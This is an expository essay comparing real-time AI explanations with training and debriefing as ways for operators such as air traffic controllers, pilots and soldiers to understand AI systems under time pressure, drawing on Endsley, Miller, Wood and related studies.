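# How operators understand AI systems under time pressure: training or explanation during operation

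## What operators need to understand, and when they can learn it

Air traffic controllers, pilots, drivers, nurses and soldiers now work with AI systems that propose or carry out actions, while the person, or operator, remains responsible for the result. To supervise such a system, operators need some knowledge of how it works and what it is doing at the moment, and they may have only seconds to apply that knowledge. They can get it from training, from explanations the system gives while they work, or from a mix of the two planned by their employer.

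*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden supervised an AI agent in a simulated sector. The agent took over arriving flights, cleared them to climb or descend, and passed them to the next sector. When two aircraft at the same altitude were on course to meet, it advised a new heading for one of them. The controller could accept the heading, adjust it by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, or change its altitude instead. Controllers in Sweden could also reject the advice.

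The simplest version of the display showed the advice as a line indicating the new heading. A second version added a diagram with the unsafe headings in red. The fullest version also gave a reason in text, including how far apart the agent aimed to keep the two aircraft. The experiment's traffic scenarios put up to 22 aircraft in the sector at once, so time spent on the advice left less time for everything else.

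### Situation awareness, mental models and workload

To judge advice to turn one aircraft fifteen degrees to the right, a controller needs to understand the traffic. Human factors researchers call this understanding situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), written by a US expert committee chiefly with military operations in mind, uses the engineer Mica Endsley's definition, which has three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next.

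Perception means seeing the two aircraft, their altitudes and headings, and the agent's line. Comprehension means realising that the aircraft's paths will bring them too close together. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) simulated British airspace, where aircraft must stay 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart. Projection means working out where the turned aircraft will be in a few minutes, and whether a third flight will be there too. A turn that clears the conflict on the screen can create another further along, which a controller who has not looked ahead will miss.

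The committee cites a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. That count doesn't show how many studies looked for the link and didn't find it. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley also reports that across 37 studies, people's ratings of their own situation awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures of it. A controller who has lost track of the traffic may therefore still feel comfortable accepting the turn.

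A mental model is the operator's picture of how the system works, what it can do and where it fails. It lasts longer than situation awareness, which goes out of date within minutes. According to Endsley, the mental model directs attention to the information that matters and lets people combine what they see to understand the present and forecast what will happen next.

This is why an experienced operator can learn a lot from a sparse display. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) compare this to chess, where experts read a position using patterns they remember. A controller who knows that the agent tends to choose wide margins, and which manoeuvres it selects from, can infer much of its reasoning from the heading line alone, but a newcomer can't.

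Procter and colleagues observed controllers building such a model. They asked controllers to think aloud while watching two experimental agents direct simulated traffic. One, a rule-based agent called Hawk, marked the nearby aircraft that it treated as relevant to each decision. It marked one aircraft because a faster one was catching up with it at a speed difference of 12 knots, which the controllers considered "basically nothing". They concluded that Hawk was too cautious about slow catch-ups. A controller who knew this could presumably discount the next such warning without an explanation. In another case, Hawk kept steering a flight that the controllers would have returned to its own navigation, and they could not work out why. The sessions were preliminary and the controllers were only watching, so the results show how controllers reason about an agent but very little about how fast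 they can do it.

An operator's speed depends partly on workload, the share of their limited attention and effort that current tasks demand. Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise as displays gave operators more to read, although a display could offset some of the increase by doing calculations for them. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, point out that more information could also reduce workload, since checking an agent should be easier when the operator can see the relevant facts than when they have to infer them.

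### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who supervise an automated process tend to lose track of it because they no longer control it themselves. This is the out-of-the-loop problem. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) describes research and development in air traffic control as moving from manual control to supervision, which would expose controllers to this problem. In the simulation by Westin and colleagues, the controllers were already supervising. The agent had issued the routine climbs and descents, so when a conflict appeared, the controller had to judge a turn in traffic that the agent had arranged.

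Endsley attributes the problem to poor information displays, complacency and lapses in vigilance, and the loss of mental engagement that comes with watching instead of doing. Better displays address the first cause but do much less for an operator who is looking elsewhere. Endsley concedes that people who rely on an AI system may miss a problem even when the system is transparent.

Endsley's "automation conundrum" is that the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its supervisors are to notice critical information and take over when they must. Endsley cites a study that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing and to work with it correctly. Those aircraft used conventional automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote. Endsley expects AI based on machine learning to be harder to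 supervise, because even its developers often cannot tell which features of a situation it responds to, and because its behaviour can change as it learns.

### Display transparency and explanation

The National Academies committee distinguishes two ways that information about an AI system can help an operator. Display transparency provides a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, as part of situation awareness. Explanation describes, in retrospect, the logic or factors that led to an action or recommendation. For the controller, a line marking the proposed heading is an example of display transparency, and a sentence on why the agent chose that heading over another is an explanation.

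"Backward" could mislead here, because the aircraft has not yet turned when the controller reads that sentence. The committee notes in a footnote that an explanation comes after the system has made its decision, but can reach the operator with the decision or even before it. An explanation can therefore affect what the operator does, if the operator has time to read it.

Other researchers define these terms differently. Van de Merwe and colleagues use "transparency" to mean showing what an agent is doing, why it is doing it and what it will do next, which includes much of what the committee would call explanation. An experiment on "transparency" may therefore have tested reasons, status information or both, and readers can tell which only from its set-up.

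Chen and colleagues' situation awareness-based agent transparency model is useful here because it separates what operators need to understand into three levels. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later statement of the model, matches each level to one of Endsley's. The advisory in the right-hand column is made up for illustration.

| Level of Chen's model | What the operator learns about the agent | Endsley's level that it supports | Example |
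|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and proposed action | Perception | Turn aircraft A right by 15 degrees |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | Comprehension | A left turn would put A in the path of aircraft C |
| 3 | The outcome it predicts, and how uncertain that is | Projection | A and B will pass 7 miles apart |

Endsley's and Chen's levels match less closely than the table suggests. Endsley's concern the whole situation and Chen's concern the agent, so a display could supply all three of Chen's levels and still leave the controller unaware of a thunderstorm that the agent's calculations ignored. Endsley's levels also build on each other, whereas Chen's are independent, so a designer can leave out one of Chen's. Chen and colleagues suggest that in a time-sensitive situation the operator may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. That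 leaves out the second level, the agent's reasons, which is the closest to an explanation.

### Before, during and after the task

An operator can learn the same piece of information before, during or after a task. Courses, planning sessions and briefings take place beforehand. During the task, the operator has the display and any further information the system can provide on request. Debriefings and reviews follow the task and also help operators prepare for the next shift.

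*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a design team that sorted information in this way. The team built a replay tool that shows, for each conflict its agent detected, the type of conflict, the strategy the agent picked from a ranked list, and the changes that followed in the agent's plan. Instructors and controllers can scroll back and forth through a finished exercise and ask whether they would have chosen the same strategy. The designers intend the tool for training scenarios and later review. They argue, as a reason for the design and not a test result, that this much detail would burden controllers needlessly in routine operation.

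The timing of information also affects what it can cover. A course can teach controllers the agent's general tendencies, such as leaving wide margins or overrating slow catch-ups, but it can't cover a specific pair of flights that will converge later. An on-screen explanation can, but the controller has to take it in while those flights are converging.

### How long operators have

The decision window is the time between the moment an operator could notice a problem and the last moment when acting still helps. It differs enormously between settings. Some simple calculations with round numbers give a sense of the scale, but they don't measure how fast people react.

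In air traffic control, the time available depends on how quickly aircraft close on each other. Westin and colleagues used a sector about 100 nautical miles across. Two jets entering it from opposite sides, each at 450 knots, would come within 5 miles of each other after a little over six minutes, and the controller would have to turn one of them well before that. In the sessions run by Procter and colleagues, Hawk was bothered by one aircraft catching up with another at 12 knots. At that rate, the gap would take 25 minutes to shrink from ten miles to five. The scenarios in Westin and colleagues' experiment each represented five minutes of flying, but the researchers kept them short partly to collect more of them, so the figure does not measure how long controllers normally get.

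Collision avoidance in the cockpit begins when the air traffic controller has failed to keep aircraft apart. Two jets flying head-on toward each other from 5 miles apart are 20 seconds from impact.

Driving can leave even less time. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 30 metres every second. If a lorry has stopped 150 metres ahead, a driver who must take over from the automation has roughly five seconds before reaching it. The driver spends part of that time looking up and working out what is happening. Endsley argues that any handover of control must give people time to rebuild their situation awareness.

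In hospital monitoring, the time available to respond depends on the patient's condition. Staff must respond at once to an alarm for a stopped heart. When a system warns that a patient may be developing an infection, a nurse or doctor usually has time to examine the patient and read the chart, and perhaps to ask why the system raised the warning.

The time available to operators varies widely, even within one field. The US Federal Aviation Administration began introducing an AI planning tool called SMART around Washington in 2026. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, it helps staff plan hours, days or weeks ahead, and they are supposed to review its suggestions before anyone acts on them. KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) adds that the tool serves traffic managers, who handle routes and schedules, while controllers still keep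 aircraft apart. A traffic manager with an afternoon to consider a rerouting can read a page of reasons. At the other extreme, some systems act too fast for anyone to step in before an error happens. For these, the National Academies committee envisions looser oversight, in which people can still switch the automation off or change how it behaves.

Researchers disagree about the cases in between, where a person can still act but has little time to think. Some, including Endsley, hold that operators' knowledge of AI systems will become outdated as the systems learn, so operators need information from the system while they work. Others, including Christopher Miller, hold that operators under pressure have no attention to spare for this information, so they have to develop their understanding of the system before or after the task.

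## The case for explanations during operation

Mica Endsley has argued since at least 2015 that operators need information from an AI system while they are working with it. An early statement is the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), which Endsley signed as the service's chief scientist. It gives the views of that office, not official policy. Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) tied the issue to the automation conundrum, in which a supervisor who has lost track of a reliable system must catch up quickly when it fails. Endsley also chaired the committee that wrote *Human-AI Teaming*, so the argument comes largely from one researcher, although several institutions seem to support it. However, the National Academies also list Christopher Miller, a prominent opponent, as a member of the committee. The committee's report describes both positions on timing and calls for research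 to settle the matter.

Endsley claims that training will always leave gaps, and that some of them can be filled only with information from the system during the task. Endsley doesn't oppose training, and the Air Force document calls for extensive joint training of airmen and their systems, including practice in situations that the systems handle badly.

### Systems that change after the course

If a system keeps learning, or its developers keep updating it, operators' mental models of it become outdated. Operators who don't hear about each change in time will make wrong predictions about what the system will do, and only the system itself can give them current information.

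In the conference talk *Explainable and Transparent AI*, Endsley (2019) said that updates could come every day, week or month, and concluded that employers "can't just train once and be done". Suppose a controller learns in spring that an agent leaves wide margins, but by autumn a new version leaves narrower ones. The controller could then misjudge whether a tight turn is normal or a mistake. Controllers who know about an update can be careful for a few weeks, but *Ironies of artificial intelligence* adds that users may not know that anything has changed.

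The U.S. Air Force also warns that two copies of a system that learns in service may learn different things. An airman who moves from one to the other would then need a mental model of each. Developers could avoid this by freezing the software before delivery, but the Air Force asks whether a frozen system would cope when circumstances change.

This argument is stronger the more often the system changes. If the system is updated once a year, the argument is weak, because the employer can brief everyone before the update goes live. No training department could keep up with daily updates. Even then, an explanation of one output may not tell the operator that the system's general behavior has changed. A short notice at the start of the shift might do that better.

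### Conditions that the course did not cover

Instructors can only teach the conditions they foresee, and neither they nor the designers can foresee them all. The Air Force document expects surprises because complex hardware has more ways to fail, complex software has more bugs, and enemies create situations that the designers never considered. The National Academies committee adds that organisations may use an AI system in settings for which its developers never trained it. An operator will eventually have to supervise a system in conditions that are new to both, and will need to know how well it is working.

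According to the Air Force document, airmen at such a moment must be able to judge how much confidence to place in the system, whether it is working properly and getting good data, whether the situation is within the range it can handle, and whether its actions will achieve the goal. A course can prepare someone to ask these questions, but a pilot can't learn from it whether a sensor is faulty today.

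Endsley used the Boeing 737 MAX 8 as an example in a 2019 talk. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down in two fatal crashes after one sensor gave false readings of the wing's angle to the airflow. A slide from the talk also shows "AOA Disagree", a message that the readings from the aircraft's two angle sensors differ. Pilots who see it know that some of the data are bad, regardless of what their training covered. But Boeing hadn't told pilots about MCAS before the first crash, so the case also supports better training.

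Relying on the system in unfamiliar conditions is risky because a system that has misread a situation will probably explain it wrongly too. If a car's software has classified a white lorry as sky, it will give a clear road as its reason for driving on. The committee acknowledges that some systems can't recognise their own limits and asks for research on how to warn people in such cases. It also reports that Endsley and others favour showing operators the facts the system is using, so that they can notice what it has left out. That works if the operator can see the lorry through the windscreen, but it helps much less if the operator has no other source of information.

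### Limited training time

Operators have limited time for training, and AI systems give them more to learn. They will therefore start work with gaps in their knowledge, which the system could fill by giving them information when they need it. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* reports that training for AI systems is often lacking, and that inadequate training on automation has contributed to many aviation accidents.

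This is the weakest of Endsley's arguments, because an employer could respond to the same evidence by lengthening the course. The Air Force document cites stronger evidence for explanations. Even highly trained pilots did not fully understand all the modes of their flight guidance systems, so long courses leave gaps too. However, operators also need practice in reading explanations, which takes up some of the training time that explanations were supposed to save.

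### Whether this particular output is wrong

Suppose an agent gives bad advice one time in fifty, and controllers learn this in training. As far as they know, every advisory, including the bad one, has a 98% chance of being sound. They can use the error rate to decide how careful to be in general, but to pick out the bad advisory, they need facts about that case, such as what data the agent used and which aircraft it took into account. Endsley therefore wants AI systems to explain why they make each recommendation.

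Controllers have other sources for these facts besides the system. They can look at the traffic and work out their own answer, and training can teach them where errors cluster. In Procter and colleagues' sessions, for example, controllers worked out that Hawk was overcautious about slow catch-ups. The argument is strongest for errors that look like ordinary advice, such as a sensible turn calculated from an out-of-date altitude, because an operator can't spot those by knowing how the agent usually behaves.

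Endsley's own work also gives a reason to doubt that an explanation will expose the error. People tend to start from the system's recommendation and then look for information that confirms it, which a fluent explanation can provide. The Air Force document warns that faulty advice makes mistakes more likely and that consulting a decision aid can lengthen the decision. It favors systems that critique a human plan. With such a system, the controller would choose a turn first, and the system would then point out that the turn leads toward another aircraft. People would still receive information during operation, but only after forming their own view.

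### Answering for the decision

Endsley's accountability argument is about fairness, while the other arguments concern whether operators will understand the system well enough to act correctly. If an organisation holds someone responsible for approving an AI system's output, it should give that person the means to judge that output. The person therefore needs the reasons for the output before approving it, rather than at the debriefing.

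The Air Force document bases its argument on a 2012 Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise judgment over the use of force. The document infers that an airman who must answer for a decision should get enough help from the system to make it well. Outside the military, an air traffic controller who turns a flight on an agent's advice may have to justify the turn within minutes to a supervisor or the controller of the next sector. *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* notes that operators often have to explain the situation to others in the decision chain.

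This argument would hold even if explanations didn't improve decisions, because it would still be unfair to blame people who had no grounds for judging the output. But it requires that operators can use the explanations they get. If a reason appears for four seconds while the controller is talking to another flight, an investigator could later use the log to show that the controller had the reason on screen. The explanation would then have moved blame onto the controller without helping the decision. The grounds also don't have to come from the AI system. A controller who has checked that a turn is safe can defend it without knowing why the agent chose it.

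### Fitting an explanation into a short window

Designers who accept these arguments have to make explanations quick to use, and one way is to show the reason as a picture. The Air Force document calls for concise visual or textual explanations, and the National Academies committee reports that researchers generally recommend simple graphics built into the display. In Westin and colleagues' experiment, controllers could see from the red diagram which headings were unsafe, without reading a sentence. Pictures suit spatial reasons, but it's harder to draw a reason such as a departing flight having been given a later slot.

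Another approach is to show a one-line explanation and give more detail on request. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to an assistant for the control tower at Alicante airport in Spain. The assistant suggests the order in which aircraft should use the single runway. A model predicts when each arriving flight will land, and an optimiser then looks for the order that gets the last aircraft on or off the runway soonest. The order can change when an arriving aircraft alters its speed or a departing one starts its engines, and the controller may want to know why.

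Construal level theory is a psychological account of how people think about near and distant things. They picture a distant event in outline and a near one in concrete detail. McDermott and Folds had used the theory to divide military information into six levels, from a headline that takes about ten seconds to absorb to a complete record that takes more than an hour. Venditti and colleagues adapted these for the tower and dropped the levels that controllers found unnecessary. Four remained:

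- an overview of expected traffic, to be absorbed in under 5 seconds
- the new sequence and the main reason for a change, in under 10 seconds, with the reason shown when the controller hovers over an aircraft's number
- the data and steps behind the change, in under a minute, shown on a click
- a log of all changes in the session, for debriefing, in one to five minutes

The very short text at the second level gives the time at which the aircraft should use the runway and, after a swap, the callsign of the aircraft it changed places with. It is fast to read, but the time is more the optimiser's result than a reason for it. A controller who wants to know what caused the swap would probably have to click.

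The reading times are also design targets. The theory describes how people picture events, but it doesn't imply that a busy controller can absorb the second level in ten seconds. Venditti and colleagues had tried the design only in early sessions with rough prototypes and planned a more realistic test for the end of 2025.

### Adapting explanations to the operator's state

Asking for detail takes attention, which an overloaded operator has little of. Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, propose adjusting explanations automatically during emergencies. Sensors would record the operator's brain activity, heartbeat and eye movements, and software would use this data to estimate workload, stress and mood. The explanation could come before an action that might puzzle the operator, as in "Avoiding unstable debris ahead", or after the operator hesitates.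 Under heavy workload it would last two or three seconds and give only a summary. Once the situation calmed down, the operator could get the individual steps.

The proposal uses fuzzy logic, which lets a measurement belong partly to two categories. On its scale from 0 to 1, a workload of 0.6 counts as two-thirds "medium" and one-third "high". Rules turn these categories into an estimate of how far the operator trusts the system. For instance, high workload, high stress and a negative mood together imply low trust. The trust estimate and the context determine the timing, length and detail of the next explanation.

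Fernando and colleagues propose this system but leave building it and evaluating it in simulated emergencies to future work. Some of the rules conflict and would need attention first. For example, an operator who is busy but calm and cheerful, and whose system is performing well, fits one rule for low trust and another for high trust.

A more serious problem is that the framework aims to raise trust. In one scenario, the software detects stress in someone supervising a search drone and plays the message "Clear path detected. High certainty." If the operator is stressed because they have noticed an obstacle that the drone missed, the message encourages them to rely on the drone when it is wrong. Fernando and colleagues recognise that explanations can distort trust, and they call for safeguards, but heart rate alone can't show whether a worried operator is right.

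### One advisory at three levels of detail

A made-up case shows what a layered explanation could add. An agent advises the controller to turn aircraft A right by 15 degrees to keep it away from aircraft B. Both are at 35,000 feet. A third aircraft, D, is off to the right and was climbing to 37,000 feet, but the controller has just told its pilot by radio to stop at 35,000. The advice is wrong because the agent has no record of that call and still predicts that D will pass above A.

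| Level of detail | What the controller sees | What the controller can check |
|---|---|---|
| The advice, always on screen | A line for the new heading, and "Passes B at 7 miles" | Whether 7 miles is enough, and whether other traffic lies near the line |
| A one-line reason, on hovering | "Left turn conflicts with C. D will be above A." | Whether C really blocks a left turn, and whether D is still climbing |
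| The full data, on a click | Each aircraft's speed, altitude and cleared altitude, and the predicted gaps for every option | Whether the agent's data are current, and whether a rejected option is better |

A controller given only the advice must notice D and work out where both aircraft will be to catch the error. The one-line reason includes the false assumption, so a controller who remembers the radio call can reject the advice immediately. One who has forgotten the call may need the full data, which show D cleared to 37,000 feet but level at 35,000. The controller could then stop the turn, although finding that row among the others takes time.

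### When attention is scarcest

The main objection is that operators receive the explanation when they have the least attention to give it. Suppose the controller has two minutes left to turn A. If the full data take a minute to absorb, which is the most that Venditti and colleagues allow for their third level, the controller spends half the available time on one pair of aircraft while the rest of the sector waits. Busy traffic also produces more conflicts, so the controller has more explanations to read and less time for each.

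Endsley accepts much of this, conceding in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that people making real-time decisions often can't dig into complex explanations and that trying to can easily overload them. Endsley proposes putting more of the information in the display itself, and in the 2019 talk described transparency as part of the interface that operators are already using. In the example, the screen could show D's expected path beside A's, labelled with the altitude that the agent assumes. The controller would no longer have to find D, recall its clearance and project its position before spotting the error. Reading the label takes a little attention, but less than searching for the facts and inferring what the agent has assumed.

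The committee found some support for this in workload studies. It cites five in which more transparency did not raise reported workload, and one in which information about uncertainty did. Clutter remains a problem, though. If the screen showed an assumed path for each of 22 aircraft, the controller would have to search again. The designers would have to let the agent select which aircraft to mark, and an agent that predicts D will be out of the way might not mark it. The Air Force document advises against directing people's attention this way unless the selection is highly reliable, because people find it hard to recover from a bad selection.

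Endsley's reply also supports display transparency more strongly than it supports explanation. The label beside D shows the agent's prediction but leaves the reasoning to the controller. In the webinar *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley treats explainable AI mainly as a way to build mental models. The committee likewise expects explanations in fast-moving situations to help mainly by preparing the operator for future situations. A controller with two minutes may still have time for a one-line reason. For a driver with five seconds, Endsley's position supports a better display but gives little reason to add an explanation.

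## The case for understanding built in training and review

Christopher Miller, a human factors researcher, objects to the timing of explanations given during operation. Employers usually introduce automation because people have too much to do, and reading explanations while they work uses up some of the attention the automation was supposed to free. In 2018 Miller proposed moving most of this information to training, planning and debriefing, when operators are less busy. He called this approach displaced transparency.

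In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Wood (2024) makes the related argument that soldiers need to predict what a system will do, and that explanations help them much less than they help engineers. Miller wants operators to learn a system's reasons at a better time, but Wood doubts they need the reasons much at all.

### Saving attention and then spending it

Miller accepts that transparency generally improves situation awareness and trust, and often performance. But few of the experiments behind that finding tested people who were overloaded and short of time. Those that measured workload mostly used coarse questionnaires, in which participants rated afterwards how demanding a task felt. The workload studies that the National Academies committee cited also relied on self-reports. A controller could rate two sessions as equally demanding despite spending less time watching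 the rest of the sector in one of them.

This criticism weakens the evidence that explanations are harmless, but it doesn't show that they overload people. Miller only suspects that overloaded operators will at best take in part of the information and at worst miss something urgent while reading. In some settings an enemy jams the radio and the information can't reach them, or a spacecraft is so far away that its messages arrive late.

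People who use such systems already do most of their controlling before and after operation, when they set goals and limits and judge the results. Miller argues that they can also get information about the system at those times. Most of the information in Chen's three levels of transparency is available then. Operators can settle what the system will try to achieve in a planning session, and review how it assessed the situation and why it acted as it did in a debriefing. Miller later extended the idea to a system's whole life, starting with its design, and called this lifecycle transparency.

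### What a shared plan tells the supervisor

Miller illustrates this with a military reconnaissance mission involving a supervisor and a subordinate, where the subordinate could be a person or a machine. Beforehand, they agree that the subordinate will spend the first hour travelling to the search area and the second searching it. If it has found a target by the end of the second hour, it will stay and monitor the target for another hour. Otherwise it will head for the exit point.

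After 45 minutes the supervisor has heard nothing, but the plan still says a good deal about where the subordinate should be. It should be about three-quarters of the way to the search area, travelling there in order to search, and due to start searching in 15 minutes. That covers its present activity, its reason and its next step, without a single message. Later on, very short messages are enough:

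| Time since the start | Message | What the supervisor can infer from the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0:45 | None | It is on its way to the search area and will start searching at 1:00 |
| 1:30 | "Target found" | It will stay and monitor the target from 2:00 |
| 2:15 | "Monitoring" | It found a target during the search |
| 2:30 | "Fuel leak" | It will have to stop monitoring, and needs enough fuel to get home from roughly this position |

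The plan also makes misunderstandings easier to clear up. Suppose the supervisor missed the report of a target, expected the subordinate to leave, and now asks, "Why are you monitoring?" The plan allows only one reason for monitoring, so both sides know what information the supervisor missed.

Miller concedes that the supervisor's picture can be wrong if the plan has failed and no message gets through. After 45 minutes of silence, an aircraft that has crashed looks the same to the supervisor as one that is on schedule. The supervisor knows from the plan what should be happening, but still needs some signal to know whether it is.

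The savings are also large here because the plan has only one decision point. An agent directing 22 aircraft could meet too many different conflicts for anyone to review before the shift. The agent's designers and the controllers could still agree on general policies, such as how far apart the agent keeps aircraft and whether it favors turns over altitude changes. But controllers would then have to apply these policies to each conflict themselves, which also takes some attention.

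### Reconciling mental models

Miller explains why planning and debriefing would work by borrowing an idea from Subbarao Kambhampati, Tathagata Chakraborti and colleagues, computer scientists who study robots that make plans. They criticise systems that present their reasoning in the system's own terms, which the researchers call "soliloquy". If a person and a machine would choose the same action from the same facts, neither needs to explain the choice. A person needs an explanation mainly when their mental model differs from the machine's, so a good explanation should address the difference. The researchers call this "model reconciliation".

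Suppose a controller thinks that 5 miles between two aircraft is enough, but an agent aims for 8 to allow for errors in the wind forecast. The controller will find many of the agent's turns needlessly wide. An instructor can explain all of those turns in advance by explaining the 8-mile target once. A debriefing can also explain a habit that nobody had noticed before. In Miller's example, a supervisor learns that a teammate likes to finish missions quickly. On the next mission, when the signs of a target are ambiguous, the supervisor can guess that the teammate will leave instead of staying to monitor.

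This works for lasting differences, but not for one that arose a minute ago, such as the missing radio call in the example of aircraft D. The agent couldn't have reported that error as a departure from the plan either, because nothing in its data had changed.

Another weakness Miller mentions is that people ask for explanations when they notice a disagreement, so they may not ask if they wrongly assume that they and the system agree. Thorough training could make that assumption more common. Miller also warns that planning and debriefing can lead to groupthink, or to treating departures from safe practice as normal.

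### Evidence from human teams

Miller cites a 1999 paper on adaptive team coordination by Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty to support the claim that people who have trained together need fewer words. The paper appears to build on a US Navy experiment from a few years earlier. *Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training* (Serfaty, 1996) describes sixty military officers working in teams of five in a simulated combat information centre, the room where a warship's crew tracks nearby ships and aircraft. The training taught them to rely less on questions and answers and more on anticipating what their teammates needed. As performance improved, especially under high stress, the way the teams communicated also changed dramatically.

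Green (1994), a participant at one of the experiment's two sites, reports in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* that six teams took part there, two of them as a control group. Each team played two combat scenarios before the training and two after it, one easier and one more stressful each time. Green concluded that the training made a significant difference to performance but found no conclusive effect of the stress level. With so few teams, the analysis could easily have missed such an effect. The stressful scenarios may also be a poor test of Miller's argument, because they may not have overloaded the officers.

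The experiment also doesn't separate training from communication during the task. According to Green, the experimenters prompted the officer leading each team to share an assessment of the situation from time to time. The others then needed to speak up only if they had relevant information that differed from it. These short updates during the task were part of how the teams kept their mental models consistent. This fits Miller's view that preparation makes messages shorter, but it doesn't support leaving them out.

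Miller has much more evidence for debriefings. A 2013 meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples from 31 studies, covering 2,136 people, and found that debriefings improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person or team that had debriefings would do better than about 75% of those that hadn't. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call this an improvement of about 25%, which seems to refer to the move from the 50th to the 75th percentile, not to 25% more output. The average effect was similar for teams and individuals, for simulated and real tasks, and for medical and other settings.

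The meta-analysis counted a session as a debriefing only if participants worked out lessons for themselves, discussed specific events, drew on more than one source of information, and aimed at improvement instead of a grade. It excluded sessions in which people just received feedback, so a system that plays back its reasons to a silent operator would not count. The replay tool for air traffic control described earlier comes closer, since its users can judge the agent's choices for themselves. However, the meta-analysis measured how well people performed, not how well they understood a partner.

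All of this evidence concerns people working with people. Human teammates share a language and a profession, and can usually tell from a colleague's face or voice when that colleague has misunderstood. Miller admits that it won't be easy to measure how far a person's model differs from a machine's. Kambhampati and colleagues had largely avoided this difficulty by testing their method on simulated people whose models a computer could read. Miller also cites a robot that got 44% to 75% better at avoiding conflicts over shared resources once it could model a person's reasoning. That result was calculated, and it concerns a robot predicting a person, whereas displaced transparency requires the person to predict the robot.

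Miller presents the claims about machines as predictions that no experiment had yet tested. Giving operators information before or after the task instead of during it should improve their situation awareness and lower their workload, even when communication is restricted. Operators should also be better at predicting what the system will do in situations that nobody planned for. Miller proposes a simple test in which a robot fetches a medical kit from one of several rooms along a corridor. Researchers could vary what a person knows about where the kits are and how the robot chooses between them, and measure how well the person understands what the robot is doing. Miller leaves open how much planning is worth the effort.

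### Predicting a system without explaining it

Wood responds to the US Defense Department and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which both treat explainability as a factor in using military AI responsibly. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, and operators already use them without explanations. A missile that homes in on radar signals, for example, follows a simple rule. To use it responsibly, operators must know when it will and won't work properly, which they can learn in training without understanding its engineering.

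Some newer systems are opaque even to their engineers. If such a system operates without human supervision, nobody can read an explanation during the mission. Wood also doubts that explanations beforehand would help, because the system's behaviour depends on details such as lighting and the viewing angle to a target. A full list of possible reasons for its behaviour would be too long to use, and a short list might omit the one that matters. This is also a problem for Miller, at least where a system's behaviour depends on many small details rather than a few policies.

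When a person does supervise the system, they may have too little time for a detailed explanation, and a short one can mislead. Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. One heat map showed the parts of a photograph that an image classifier counted as evidence for a Siberian husky, and another showed the parts it counted as evidence for a transverse flute. The two maps looked almost the same. Someone who saw only the first would probably conclude that the classifier had recognised the dog for good reasons.

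Engineers can use explanations to find out why a system made a mistake and correct it. Wood fears that explanations used in the field, however, will create false assurance. Commanders might assume that anyone trained on one system can operate a similar one if they read its explanations carefully. But an explanation short enough for combat will probably omit some of the subtle factors behind a decision, and only someone who knows the system well would suspect this. Armed forces might also treat explainability as a formality and put less effort into training people and machines together.

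These are predictions about how armed forces will behave, and Wood supports them with arguments and examples, not data. A military could prevent the problem by requiring both explanations and thorough training. Wood allows for this, accepting that explanations might improve a team that already works well.

The main historical example is also ambiguous. In 1988 the crew of the US warship Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Wood argues that this could have happened even if the crew's combat system, Aegis, had been fully explainable, because the cause was poor teamwork between people, machines and other units. But the account Wood quotes also blames overconfidence in the system and a poor interface. The poor interface is a display problem, which Endsley's proposals address.

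### Handlers and their dogs

Wood compares opaque AI to the dogs that armies use in combat to show how someone can predict a system without knowing why it acts as it does. Nobody can read a dog's mind, but a handler who has trained with a dog for a long time can usually tell what it will do, including when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist might know more about why dogs act as they do and still be worse at predicting that particular dog. Wood therefore wants each AI system, or small group of linked systems, to have its own handler, who trains with it before it goes into service.

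Wood illustrates this with a pet named Buddy, who has at least six kinds of sniffing. One means he is looking for a place to relieve himself. A faster, more frantic one means he knows there is food nearby and it's time to put him on the leash. A stranger who had heard this description would still struggle, because they wouldn't know how fast Buddy normally sniffs.

The example makes a good case for familiarity, but the owner predicts what Buddy will do by watching him sniff, and so still relies on information received during the task. Training adds the ability to interpret that information. An AI system may show no comparable signs unless its designers put them on the display, which would be display transparency. The comparison is therefore a much better argument against explanations than against showing operators what the system is doing.

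Dog handlers have advantages that other operators lack. Each one works with the same dog for a long time, while an air traffic controller may work with an agent that colleagues also use and that developers update. People also have long experience with dogs in general. The mistakes of an AI system can be much stranger, as the husky and the flute suggest, and an operator might need to see many of them before noticing a pattern.

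### Obeying a command without reasons

Airline pilots already act within seconds on commands that come without explanation. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) detects nearby aircraft through their transponders and estimates when each will come closest. It usually starts with a warning, so the pilots can look for the other aircraft and prepare to respond. If the danger grows, a voice orders them to climb or descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and the instruments mark a safe vertical speed. The pilots can see the other aircraft on a display, but the system doesn't display the reason for the climb or descent command.

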